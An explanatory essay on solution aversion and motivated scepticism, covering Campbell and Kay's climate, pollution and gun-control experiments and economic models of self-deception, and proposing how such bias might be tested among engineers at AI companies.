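# Solution aversion and motivated scepticism about risk among technology developers

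## What solution aversion means and how it could be recognised

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Two researchers at Duke University, Campbell and Kay (2014), set out the idea in *Solution Aversion* to explain why American conservatives and liberals disbelieve different findings. It may also apply to people who build a technology. The usual remedy for a dangerous technology is to regulate its makers, who are often the people who know most about whether the danger is real. In artificial intelligence (AI), much of the expertise on what the newest systems can do is inside the companies that safety laws would constrain.

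The difficulty is easier to see in a smaller business. Suppose a company makes battery packs for electric scooters, and a fire-safety institute sends the owner a study which finds that packs of her design can catch fire while charging. The study comes with a draft rule that would ban the sale of this type of pack until it has passed eighteen months of certification. The company has money for about six. The owner reads the study and finds faults in it. The sample was small, the testers used a charger that few customers own, and two of the burnt packs came from a batch she had already withdrawn.

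All of that may be true, but an outsider would like to know whether she would have found the same faults, and thought them as serious, if the study had come with a plan for the government to hand out free smoke alarms.

### Wanting a conclusion

The owner has a vested interest, meaning money, career or status that a person stands to lose if others accept a claim and act on it. Through motivated reasoning, this interest could affect how she reads a study. Most later work on motivated reasoning takes its terms from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). Kunda counts as a motive any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning comes out. The motive can be a wish to be accurate or a wish to reach a particular conclusion, and psychologists call the second a directional goal. Writers now usually keep the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which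 the directional goal outweighs the wish to be accurate, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of open questions in the field. In this narrower sense, the wish for a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence.

In Kunda's account, people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their bias lies in how they search for support. Students who hope to do well, for example, may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits academic work, without noticing that they also know things that would support the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this state of mind.

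The battery maker therefore cannot simply decide that her packs are safe. If the evidence against them is strong enough, she will have to admit that they are not. Her objections to the study will also tend to identify real faults, because a weak objection would not satisfy her either. An outsider who checks each objection and finds it valid has therefore learned something about the study, but little about why she went looking for faults.

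Asking her to be careful might help, though perhaps only if the request comes before she sees the evidence. Kunda reports experiments in which subjects who expected to justify their judgments to others made fewer of the usual errors, but only if they learned this before seeing the evidence. Those subjects had no stake in the answer, so the result may not apply to people who do.

Motivated scepticism is the part of motivated reasoning in which a person holds unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard than welcome evidence of the same quality. The classic demonstration is an experiment that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992, which the psychologist Dan Gilbert describes in a passage reprinted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez told their subjects that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme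 deficiency. Each subject put a drop of saliva on a strip and watched to see whether it would turn green. Some had heard that green meant they had the deficiency, others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was bad news for the subjects hoping for green, and they stared at it a lot longer than the others before they accepted the result.

The same researchers asked people to judge a student's intelligence from unfavourable information, which they uncovered one piece at a time until they had made up their minds. Subjects who liked the student kept uncovering more in search of something favourable, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few pieces.

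The strip experiment is persuasive because everyone saw the same evidence, but it has a weakness. Most people expect to be healthy, so the blank strip was surprising as well as unwelcome to those waiting for green, and people may double-check a surprising result even when they have no preference about it.

### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion is scepticism about a problem, motivated by dislike of its proposed remedy. The subjects with the strip, by contrast, disliked the condition itself, and nobody had offered them a treatment. Campbell and Kay stress that a person can show solution aversion without any special aversion to the problem. The battery maker fears fires no more than her neighbours do, but the eighteen months would put her out of business. Campbell, quoted in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*, explained why this scepticism is an error: as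 a matter of logic, a proposed solution should not influence belief in the problem.

The two kinds of denial should respond differently to a change in the draft rule. If she doubts the study because of the rule, her doubt should fade when the rule is weakened or withdrawn, but if she doubts it because fires are horrible to think about, changing the rule will not affect her doubt.

Campbell and Kay studied political ideology, but a company owner's motive is partly money. Hutmacher and colleagues list material incentives among the goals that may set off motivated reasoning. They also report an argument that such goals do this only if they affect a person's sense of who they are, and they consider the question open. In any case, money and identity are hard to separate for someone who founded the company and designed the pack.

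### What else could explain the doubt

A developer who publicly doubts a risk may privately believe in it. This is strategic denial, and it can match solution aversion word for word, but a solution-averse developer believes what she says. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies disputes over scientific facts, says that goals steer motivated reasoning unconsciously, even when people think slowly and carefully, and that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to it. A strategic denier knows what she is doing, so the evidence that would expose her is private, such as a memo to her engineers, the insurance she buys, or, if she makes electric scooters, whether she still charges one in her own hallway overnight.

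A developer's lack of worry about a risk may also predate the job. Suppose a survey finds that engineers at battery companies worry less about battery fires than researchers at fire-safety institutes do. Engineers who thought the batteries were dangerous may never have applied for the jobs, or may have resigned, and people who worry about fires are presumably more likely to go into fire safety. A difference that arises this way, from who joins or leaves a job, is called a selection effect. A single survey of the two groups cannot show whether selection caused the difference or the job changed people's views. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people before they took the job and again some years into it.

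The remaining possibility is that she has read the study fairly and finds it weak. Ordinary disagreement about evidence is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because doing so requires a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a reader's view.

### How far the evidence should move a reader

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

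Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds express how likely the reader thought the claim was before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior odds express how likely she should think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio, or the weight of the evidence, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

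Suppose the owner thought there was a 20% chance that her packs were dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose too that the study's results are six times as probable if the packs are dangerous as they are if the packs are safe. The posterior odds are then 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or 3 to 2, so she should now put the chance of danger at 60%. Instead she puts it at 35%. That is odds of 35 to 65, or about 0.54, which is about 2.2 times her original odds. She has updated as if the results were only about 2.2 times as probable if the packs are dangerous.

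The cost of the certification rule matters when deciding what to do, but it has no place in this calculation. The owner could accept the 60% and still oppose the rule, arguing that a cheap cut-off switch would prevent the same fires without bankrupting anyone. That would be a disagreement about policy, and opposing a remedy is not by itself evidence that someone doubts the problem.

Bayes' rule, however, specifies how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one, as Kahan (2016) points out in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*. He argues that motivated reasoners go wrong at this step, because they weigh evidence by what they would lose by believing it instead of by criteria that lead towards the truth. He distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which people weigh evidence by what they already believe. His example of confirmation bias is someone sure that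 humans are not warming the climate, who concludes from a contrary report by the National Academy of Sciences that its members must lack expertise. This person counts the same doubt twice, because their low prior already lowers their final estimate and they then use it again to discount the report.

A low final figure does not reveal which of these things has happened, or whether anything went wrong. Kahan makes the point with six invented people who all agree that a climate study is three times more consistent with human-caused warming than with the alternative. Daphne starts at 33%, ends at 60% and so changes sides. Rita starts at 1% and ends at 3%. Ron and Rose do not move, because they had read the study before and had already allowed for it. By the end the average gap between Democrats and Republicans has widened, and nobody has bent the evidence. The battery study can produce the owner's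 35% in just as many ways:

| Reader of the battery study | Belief before | Weight given to the study | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the study its full weight | 20% | 6 | 60% |
| Discounts it because of the rule | 20% | 2.2 | 35% |
| Started out more doubtful, gives it full weight | 8.2% | 6 | 35% |
| Had already read it and allowed for it | 35% | 1 | 35% |
| Learns that the source has an agenda | 20% | 2.1 | 35% |

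The last row is an exception to the principle that remedies have no bearing on belief. Suppose the institute wrote the draft rule, which exempts one rival type of battery, and the owner discovers that the rival's manufacturer pays for the institute's work. The remedy has now given her evidence about the source. Perhaps a disinterested institute would publish findings like these 60% of the time if the packs were dangerous and 10% of the time if they were safe, hence the ratio of 6. If the sponsor's interest raises the 10% to 28%, the ratio drops to about 2.1, and a fair reader ends up 35% confident that the packs are dangerous.

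That is a legitimate reason for doubt, but it is also a convenient one, so it is important to check whether it applies. If a legislator read the study and drafted the rule without the institute's help, the rule is not evidence of how the institute ran its tests. An owner who discounts the institute's study because of its sponsor should also discount a reassuring study that her own trade association paid for.

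### Changing the remedy and nothing else

Outside invented examples, nobody knows a study's true likelihood ratio. Hutmacher and colleagues observe that in many experiments it is unclear what an unbiased answer would look like. They quote Taber and Lodge (2006), who doubt in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* that empirical research can settle where rational scepticism ends and bias begins. Comparing two groups of similar people avoids part of this problem. If both groups read the same evidence and differ only in what they stand to lose by believing it, they should give it the same weight, whatever the right weight is.

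Kahan argues for experiments of this form and describes one in which subjects watched a film of demonstrators accused of harassing passers-by. Some subjects heard that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion, and the rest heard that they were campaigning for gay rights. Among subjects who thought they were watching the same protest, those with opposing cultural outlooks gave opposite accounts of what the demonstrators had done. A test of solution aversion would vary the remedy. Campbell and Kay did this and found that Republicans were more willing to accept a warming forecast when it came with a free-market remedy than when it came with regulation.

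To look for solution aversion among AI developers, researchers could show engineers at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) a test result suggesting that a model gives novices real help in making a dangerous virus. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, would read that the proposed response is a licensing scheme that would delay their company's next release by a year. The other half would read that it is public funding for vaccines. All the engineers would then estimate how likely it is that the model gives such help. A lower average in the licensing group would be evidence of solution aversion, and the size of the gap would show how much of the engineers' doubt is due to the proposed remedy.

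Assigning the engineers to the two groups by lot controls for selection effects and prior beliefs, because both groups contain the same mix of people. The wording has to rule out the other explanations. The engineers should know that someone other than the testers chose the remedy; otherwise, the licensing group could reasonably suspect an agenda. The question has to be about the model's abilities rather than the chance of an epidemic, because vaccines would actually lower that chance.

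Strategic denial is harder to exclude. An engineer who believes the result may still play it down if the answer could end up in a legislative hearing. Anonymity helps, and so do accuracy incentives, which pay people for correct answers and so make it costly to say what they do not believe. But these incentives only work if somebody can check the answer within a reasonable time. Further laboratory tests could settle whether a model helps novices with a virus, but nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting that AI will cause human extinction.

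## Theories of why people disbelieve costly conclusions

A battery maker who misjudges the risk of fire can lose customers, lawsuits and eventually her company, so she has a financial reason to be right. Economists have tried to explain why she might still think wishfully. They suppose that a belief has benefits and drawbacks, like anything else a person chooses. It can be pleasant to hold, but it can lead to bad decisions. If so, people will deceive themselves most where the bad decisions harm them least.

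### Workers who decide that a dangerous job is safe

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their past actions do not fit their beliefs. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the idea in 1957. George Akerlof and William Dickens (1982) brought it into economics in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*, with a model of workers in a hazardous industry.

In the first period of the model, workers who know the true risk of an accident choose between a safe job and a dangerous one that pays more. Those who take the dangerous job can reduce their fear by coming to believe that it is safer than it is. In the second period, safety equipment becomes available at a price worth paying given the true risk, but workers who now believe the job is safe do not buy it. The workers are otherwise rational, and they change their beliefs only if they value the relief from fear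 more than what they expect to lose from the extra accidents. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that safety laws could make such workers better off.

Yang (2025), in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, gives a numerical version. A worker can take a job in a plant that uses a chemical he thinks has a 50% chance of being poisonous. The job is worth +2 to him if the chemical is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, an average of −1. During a recession his alternative is worth −4, so he takes the job. Then the economy recovers and the alternative rises to 0. He should now leave, and when he started he would have wanted to leave if this happened.

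But working with the chemical frightens him, so he lowers his estimate of the danger to calm himself. If he puts the chance of poison at p, staying is worth 2(1 − p) − 4p, or 2 − 6p, which is positive whenever p is below one third. Once he has lowered his estimate from 50% to 30%, he stays, although he has learned nothing new about the chemical.

In this theory, workers turn down a remedy because they have stopped believing in the problem. In solution aversion, the dislike of the remedy comes first and leads to the disbelief. The two theories are compatible if the remedy is itself frightening. The battery maker may dread eighteen months of certification more than she dreads a fire, and believing that her packs are safe relieves both fears.

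It is less clear whether real workers behave as Akerlof and Dickens supposed. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, cite earlier work by Viscusi which found that workers in riskier industries perceived more risk, and that those who perceived it earned higher wages. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which only 24% of those in the safest industries called their jobs dangerous, and the share rose with the injury rate. Workers evidently know something about the dangers they face, but they could still underestimate them. If every worker's estimate were twenty percentage points below the true risk, perceived risk would still rise with real risk.

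*How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) reviews more direct evidence of underestimation. In the studies it covers, construction workers underestimated the risks of routine tasks and overestimated those of tasks they seldom did. Railway shunters, who couple and uncouple train cars, also underestimated routine risks, but overestimated those of tasks with a reputation for danger. Memory can explain this pattern without a motive, because people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall examples, and a danger they face every day stops being memorable. A wish to feel safe would not obviously explain why the shunters exaggerated some of the risks of their own job.

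### The price of a comfortable belief

A toy model, simpler than the published ones and meant only as an illustration, shows what determines the amount of self-deception. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that a product is dangerous, and its maker shades her estimate down by an amount d. This brings her comfort of B·d, where B measures how much she would like the product to be safe. It also costs her C·d² in bad decisions, where C measures how much she suffers from her own mistakes. The cost rises with the square of d because a slightly wrong estimate changes only the decisions that were nearly tied, and little is lost by getting those wrong. The best d for her is the one that makes B·d − C·d² as large as possible:

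d = B / (2C)

With B = 0.2 and C = 0.5, d is 0.2, so she believes a 30% risk is 10%. If mistakes harm her ten times as much, d drops to 0.02 and she believes the risk is 28%. As long as B is above zero, she will underestimate the risk at least a little, because a very small error does her almost no harm.

C can be small even when the danger is enormous, because it measures only the harm that her own belief brings on her. A sole owner who wrongly thinks her packs are safe will sell them and face the lawsuits. If she is one of a thousand engineers with an equal say, her opinion hardly affects whether the company sells the packs, and C might be a thousandth of what it was. The formula then gives a d far larger than 0.3, so she could believe the risk was zero with almost no harm to herself. The same engineer may be accurate about how far a scooter runs on one charge, because she will hear about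 any mistake within the week.

People in her position do not all believe that the risk is zero, so something else must restrain them. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) distinguishes two ways of modelling the penalty for a false belief. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) count the losses from bad choices, as the toy model does. Other economists count the mental effort of escaping the evidence, for example by avoiding information or constructing elaborate stories. Yang's model and the one in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) are of this second kind. In both, the penalty grows as a belief moves further from the one the person started with.

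This fits Kunda's finding that people need a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. In the toy model, this need adds a penalty of E·d², where E is larger when the evidence is clear, and d becomes B / (2(C + E)). For an engineer with no influence, C is about zero, so only E limits d. If E is 1, she lowers her estimate from 30% to 20%. If the evidence is vague and E is 0.4, she lowers it to 5%.

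### How denial spreads in a company

An employee with little influence over her company still has to live with what her colleagues do. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks how their denial affects hers. In his model, a group of people work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it, good or bad. Each then decides whether to put in effort, which has a cost. What each person finally receives is:

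payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × colleagues' average effort]

Here θ is the project's value, which is high after good news and low after bad news, and α is the share of a person's payoff that depends on her own effort. Effort can be anything that advances the plan, such as issuing more loans or shipping more battery packs.

Between hearing news about a project and learning its outcome, people look forward to the result or dread it. Bénabou calls this anticipatory utility and sets it equal to the payoff a person expects, multiplied by a number s for how much such feelings matter to her. She can accept bad news and stop work. She can also ignore it, explain it away or forget it, and carry on as if the news had been good. Denial makes the wait more pleasant, but she then works on a project she should have dropped.

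This example replaces Bénabou's symbols with invented numbers to make the steps easier to follow. Suppose that if everyone works, the project brings each person 10 after good news and −10 after bad news. A fifth of that comes from the person's own effort and the rest from colleagues' effort. Working itself counts as −1 for each person, s is 0.25, and the news is good 80% of the time. Denial takes no mental effort.

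Now bad news arrives, and her colleagues accept it and stop work. If she stops too, her total is 0. If she denies the news and keeps working, she loses 1 from her effort and 2 from her own misguided work, and gains 2.5 from looking forward to a payoff of 10. Her total is then −0.5, so she is better off accepting the news.

Suppose instead that her colleagues deny the news and keep working. She will lose 8 from their work whatever she does. If she accepts the news, she also loses 2 from dreading that loss while she waits, for a total of −10. If she joins them in denial, she loses 1 to effort and her loss from the project rises to the full 10, but she gains 1.5 from hope. Her hope is weaker than before because someone who always forgets bad news cannot quite trust her memory of good news, so she falls back on the 80% chance and expects 6 instead of 10. Her total is −9.5, so denial is now the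 better choice.

| | Colleagues accept the bad news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | 0 | −10 |
| She denies it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

Bénabou uses the term "Mutually Assured Delusion" for denial that spreads because other people's denial makes the truth worse, and so harder to face. This mechanism requires neither pressure to conform nor private information that people try to infer by copying each other. The same people could therefore react to the same news with shared realism or shared denial, and in either case no individual would have a reason to change. Everyone is much better off with shared realism, but no one can bring it about alone.

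The mechanism reverses if the project is still worth something after bad news. Suppose it brings each person 2 instead of −10 if everyone works. Her colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm then leaves her 1.6 better off than if they had stopped, so the bad news is less frightening and she has less reason to avoid it. Denial therefore limits itself, though it may not disappear, because people who care enough about feeling hopeful will deny the news anyway. Bénabou's example of this case is a bank making ordinary mortgages, which stay profitable in a mild recession. His examples of the opposite case are firms like Enron and Lehman Brothers, whose strategies could ruin everyone who worked there.

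He also cites Enron to explain why he doubts that employees in such firms are just pretending. Enron's employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. They could have sold at almost any point, but most never did. He makes a similar point about managers in the mortgage business who bought houses near the peak of the market.

Bénabou expects collective denial most where a new and complex technology is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster, and where people cannot easily escape the consequences of their colleagues' mistakes. A frontier AI developer seems to fit the first condition. Its engineers can presumably find other jobs, but leaving would not protect them if the danger is to everyone. Bénabou mentions global warming as a problem that nobody can opt out of and no individual can do much to change.

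### What the theories predict

Together the theories give several predictions that evidence could contradict:

- People should distort more when they have more to gain from a belief. In Bénabou's version for asset markets, those who have invested more are more likely to carry on despite bad news, and he counts skills that are useful in only one industry as an investment. A worse possible disaster, however, can push either way. It makes mistakes more costly, which favours realism, but it also makes the truth more frightening to someone whose colleagues are in denial.
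- Vaguer evidence should allow more distortion, because it is easier to explain away. Clear test results should bring people with different interests closer together.
- People should distort more when their own belief has less effect on what happens to them. The same person should be more accurate about questions on which an error would soon hurt her.
- Doubts about a danger should grow after a person commits herself to a job or a design, even if she learns nothing new. Selection effects would instead make new recruits optimistic from their first day. If workers mainly learn from experience, they should become more accurate with time.
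- In a hierarchy, denial and realism should spread mostly from the top down. A manager's delusions can cost workers their jobs, whereas a manager loses little if the workers are too keen.

A belief may also bring more than comfort. Bénabou cites William von Hippel and Robert Trivers's theory that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A battery maker who sincerely believes her packs are safe will probably be a better witness against the certification rule than one who is lying. This advantage would make solution aversion useful to a company in much the same way as strategic denial, and would add to the stakes in the first prediction.

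### Whether the models can explain anything at all

One objection is that a theory of this kind can fit almost any belief. Nobody can observe B directly, and in the toy model some value of B will account for whatever a person believes. An observer who dislikes the belief can always suppose that B was high. The theory can even fit people who exaggerate a danger. Bénabou notes that if people care more about avoiding disappointment than about feeling hopeful, his equations describe "defensive pessimism" instead of denial.

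Psychologists had a similar complaint before economists took up the idea. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, observed that revisions had changed Festinger's theory so much that it might be called a different one. Later versions had dropped some of his original examples, and the motive they proposed was protecting self-esteem instead of keeping beliefs consistent.

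The theory is also easy to use against one's opponents. FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), an essay from an American free-market foundation, objects that Akerlof and Dickens used dissonance to justify safety laws without asking whether it also affects the people who make laws. It describes legislators, officials and campaigners who stir up public fears, such as fear of global warming, and then offer to relieve them. It is reasonable to ask about the motives of people whose budgets depend on a danger, and of researchers whose careers depend on AI being dangerous. But the planet was warming, and studying the interests of the Environmental Protection Agency could not have established that.

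The reply is that the models predict a good deal about how beliefs should change, though little about any single belief. An experimenter who cannot measure B can still raise or lower it. Bénabou points out that experimenters can also directly observe and manipulate the losses from mistakes. If beliefs stayed just as distorted when the motive disappeared, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

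Some of the predictions are also odd enough that they could easily be proved wrong. *Crime and Punishment Again*, by Dickens, shows that harsher punishments can increase crime when people experience cognitive dissonance. When punishments are mild, law-abiding people need another reason not to steal, so they may persuade themselves that crime does not pay and then pass up a good opportunity to steal. A severe punishment is reason enough, so they never have to persuade themselves and may take the opportunity.

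Bénabou describes two experiments that come close to removing the motive. Over several rounds, the researchers told subjects how they ranked on an intelligence test and paid them for accurate estimates of their rank. The subjects gave bad news less weight than Bayes' rule requires, but followed the rule more closely when the news was good. The bias disappeared when the ranks were random and so unrelated to intelligence.

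## The original solution aversion experiments

The intelligence-test experiments removed people's motive for bias by making the result meaningless. Campbell and Kay instead described the same problem to everyone and varied the proposed solution. Their article contains one correlational study and three experiments, on climate change, air pollution and violent break-ins. Duke Today reported that each experiment had between 120 and 188 participants, who answered online.

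The two researchers wanted to explain why Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. Others had proposed that the parties differ in how frightening they find climate change itself. Campbell, quoted in HuffPost (2014), thought that conservatives were particularly scared of the solution everyone talks about.

### Study 1: the party gap and the expected cost of the remedies

In the correlational study, Campbell and Kay asked Republicans and Democrats about climate science, the economic effects of the usual remedies for climate change, and free markets. A sceptics' blog post, The NESS's *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014), quotes each party's average answers. The last column below divides each gap between the parties by the typical spread of answers within a party, so that gaps on different scales can be compared.

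| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the climate science | 60% | 80.85% | |
| How likely it is that humans are causing climate change | 4.83 | 6.49 | 1.2 |
| Effect of the remedies on the economy (lower is worse) | −0.42 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Support for free markets | 82.24 | 58.59 | 1.0 |

Most Republicans in the sample agreed with the science, though by a smaller majority than Democrats. People who expected the remedies to do more economic harm were also more sceptical. Campbell and Kay concluded that the party gap may be partly due to a conflict between Republican values and the best-known remedies.

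Psychologists call this kind of explanation mediation. Being a Republican makes a person expect more harm from the remedies, and expecting harm makes the person more sceptical. A simple version of the calculation is:

part of the gap explained = party gap in expected harm × effect of expected harm on scepticism

The second factor is the effect of expected harm on belief among people of the same party. Measured in standard deviations, this effect is a correlation, so it cannot be more than 1. The party gap in expected harm is about 0.5, so expected harm can explain at most about 0.5 of the 1.2 gap in belief about human causation, or a little over 40%. With a correlation of 0.4, it would explain less than a fifth. The true share could be larger, because one question about the economy only crudely measures how much somebody dislikes a remedy, but most of the gap probably has other causes.

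The correlation would also be expected if beliefs about warming shaped opinions of the remedy. Someone who thinks the planet is not warming has good reason to expect a carbon tax to cost more than it saves. People may also take both opinions from the same politicians. The researchers therefore had to choose the remedy themselves to find out whether it affects the belief.

### Study 2: one forecast with two remedies

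In the second study, everyone read that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, forecast 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit of warming in the 21st century and attributed it to humans. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to read quotations from one of two versions of a speech written for the study. According to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the speaker in one version cited the forecast and explained how the United States could help stop climate change, and profit from doing so, by leading the world in green technology. In the other, the country would lead the world in restrictive emissions policies.

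Afterwards the participants answered questions about how much temperatures would rise, whether humans were contributing and whether humans could fix the problem. Among Republicans, 55% of those who had read about green technology expected temperatures to rise at least as much as the forecast, compared with 22% of those who had read about regulation. Republicans who had read about green technology were also far more likely to accept that humans were causing climate change. Democrats' answers did not differ according to which remedy they had read about.

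The theory depends on an interaction, meaning that the remedy affects one group more than another. Here the remedy moved Republicans by 33 percentage points and Democrats by roughly zero. If both parties had moved by 33 points, the simplest explanation would have been that one speech was more convincing.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. None of the three experiments had more than 188 participants, so an even split would put at most 47 in each combination of party and speech. With 47 Republicans reading each version, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about 14 to 52 points, and with 30 it would be about 10 to 56. Small experiments that find a statistically significant effect also tend to overestimate it, because only a large gap reaches significance in a small sample. The researchers told Duke Today that larger samples and more specific methods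 would give a clearer picture.

The other 78% did not necessarily deny climate change. A Republican who expected a rise of 2.5 degrees would have counted as disagreeing with the forecast, just like one who thought global warming was a hoax. A cut-off can also make a small change of mind look large. If Republicans' estimates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree, the average would need to rise by only about 0.45 degrees to take the share above the cut-off from 22% to 55%. With a standard deviation of two degrees, it would need to rise by 1.8 degrees.

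Lowering a forecast by even half a degree is an error if the remedy caused the change, but it is a much milder reaction than rejecting the problem. The question about human causation comes closer to measuring rejection. Republicans' answers to that question also shifted, which is probably better evidence for solution aversion than the better-known percentages.

Because there were only two groups, the experiment also cannot show whether the regulation speech lowered belief or the green-technology speech raised it. In Study 1, where nobody offered a remedy, 60% of Republicans accepted climate science. This might suggest that the regulation speech lowered belief, but the comparison is weak because the question in Study 1 was different. If the green-technology speech raised belief, Republicans were attracted to that solution and not necessarily averse to regulation. *Solution spillover* (Kafka,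 Campbell and Kay, 2025) later reported both solution aversion and solution attraction in experiments on how important people consider an issue.

The speeches also differed in mood. One promised profits and the other restrictions, so Republicans may have responded to optimism rather than to free markets. Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, review experiments that make this a serious possibility. In one, by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, frightening messages about global warming backfired among people who tend to defend the existing social system, while optimistic messages made them less sceptical. Such people are more often conservative, so an effect of mood could look like an effect of ideology. But Rode and Ditto call the evidence on emotional messages mixed, and in another experiment they review, an optimistic message made people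 think climate change less risky. An optimistic speech about regulation would have helped separate the two explanations.

A Republican might also have inferred from the regulation speech that the speaker was a political opponent, and wondered whether he had picked his facts to suit his policy. The battery maker had the same suspicion about an institute that writes its own rule. Here it is a weaker reason to doubt the forecast, because the speaker was only repeating the IPCC's forecast in both versions.

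### Study 3: air pollution and free-market Republicans

Study 2 alone cannot establish that belief in free markets made the regulation speech unwelcome, because Republicans and Democrats also differ in many other ways, such as which news they follow and whom they trust. In Study 3, Campbell and Kay compared Republicans with one another and changed the subject to air pollution that damages the lungs. Participants read about either a free-market remedy or government regulation, then judged how likely such pollution was to cause health problems.

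The remedy mattered more to people with a stronger free-market ideology. They accepted the science more readily when it came with the free-market remedy. A standard way to test for such a pattern is to fit an equation like this one:

perceived risk = a + b·M + c·F + k·(M × F)

M is 1 for people who read about the market remedy and 0 for those who read about regulation, and F is the strength of a person's free-market ideology. Switching from regulation to the market remedy changes a person's answer by b + k·F. Solution aversion predicts that k is above zero, so the change increases with F. With invented values of b = 0 and k = 0.02, the switch would raise the answer by 1.6 points for someone who scores 80 on ideology and by 0.6 points for someone who scores 30. A negative c would mean only that people with a stronger free-market ideology worry less about pollution when the remedy is regulation,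 which could have many causes.

VICE News reported the same pattern in the climate experiment, where the remedy had the greatest effect on those who believed most strongly in the free market. Campbell took this to mean that the bias comes from personal ideology, not group membership. Kahan instead attributes much of the dispute over climate change to people's need to stay in good standing with those who share their identity.

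Study 3 supports Campbell's reading but does not settle the matter, because the researchers could randomly assign the remedy but not participants' ideology. The Republicans who care most about free markets may also be the most loyal to their party, and a loyal Republican could dislike regulation mainly because the other party proposes it. Air pollution was a good topic for limiting this problem. The damage it does to lungs is presumably less tied to party identity than climate change is, so fewer participants would have already held a position taken from their party.

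### Study 4: gun control and violent break-ins

Campbell told VICE News he thought the free-market remedy had drawn no reaction from Democrats in Study 2 because it did not threaten them. It still dealt with a problem they cared about, he said, and most Democrats agree with some free-market ideas. That is plausible, but it means that neither speech offered Democrats a remedy they disliked, so the study could not rule out that Republicans were simply more prone to this kind of bias. To choose between these explanations, the researchers needed a problem with a remedy that liberals oppose.

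One experiment concerned violence by home intruders. Participants identified themselves as supporters of gun control or of gun rights, then read about the problem alongside an argument for either tighter or looser gun laws. Supporters of gun control rated the violence as significantly less severe when the proposed remedy was looser laws. Supporters of gun rights rated it as less severe when the remedy was tighter laws, but The NESS quotes the paper as calling this difference only directional, which usually means it was not statistically significant.

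This is the paper's best evidence against the idea that conservatives are uniquely biased, because a similar design found bias in people on the other side of politics. Oddly, gun-rights supporters did not clearly react to a remedy that many of them strongly oppose. The sample may have been too small to detect their reaction. Or they may worry about intruders whatever the remedy, since self-defence is a common reason for owning a gun. If so, a person's other reasons for believing in a problem can outweigh dislike of a remedy.

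The two groups in the gun experiment may have imagined different crimes when they rated how serious the violence was, which could explain some of the difference between their ratings. Tighter gun laws make most sense if burglars carry guns, and looser laws make most sense if homeowners lack them. The climate experiment doesn't have this weakness, because a forecast of 3.2 degrees means the same thing whether the remedy is a tax or a new kind of solar panel.

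### How Campbell and Kay interpret the results

Campbell and Kay make a more modest claim than some headlines about their work suggested. In a passage that the Niskanen Center quotes, they write that scepticism about climate change and environmental science "may be caused in part" by what the solutions imply for people's ideological values. They offer this as an alternative to the view that some groups just dislike science or deny catastrophes in general.

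Kay told Duke Today that solution aversion predicts both which problems people will deny and who will deny each one, because the people most threatened by a solution should be the most likely to deny the problem. A theory that conservatives distrust science would not predict the behaviour of gun-control supporters in Study 4. A case where a remedy bothered one group far more than another, but both believed in the problem equally, would count against Kay's account.

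The authors connect their results to two older ideas, which The NESS summarises. System justification is the tendency to defend the social system one lives in. Cognitive coherence is the tendency to keep one's beliefs, both factual and moral, consistent with each other. Someone who accepts that warming is dangerous but rejects every serious remedy has to live with the thought of letting the damage happen, so it is easier to decide that the danger is small.

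This account may explain why changing the proposed solution could help. A person can escape the dilemma honestly by accepting the problem and proposing a different solution, as the battery maker could with her cut-off switch. The green-technology speech gave Republicans such a solution, so they no longer needed to doubt the forecast.

Campbell told Physics Today (*Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science*, 2014) that the paper names a concept that motivated reasoning theory had already suggested. He saw its contribution as bringing earlier work together and running controlled tests on several topics.

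Campbell and Kay also made an unusual choice of what to measure. Rode and Ditto group the climate experiment with other studies of how to present climate policy, many of which measured support for the policy itself. In one, David Hardisty and colleagues found that calling a charge a "carbon offset" instead of a "carbon tax" removed the political divide over whether to support it. Campbell and Kay found that the policy affected people's opinion of the climate, which is more surprising than a label affecting their opinion of a policy.

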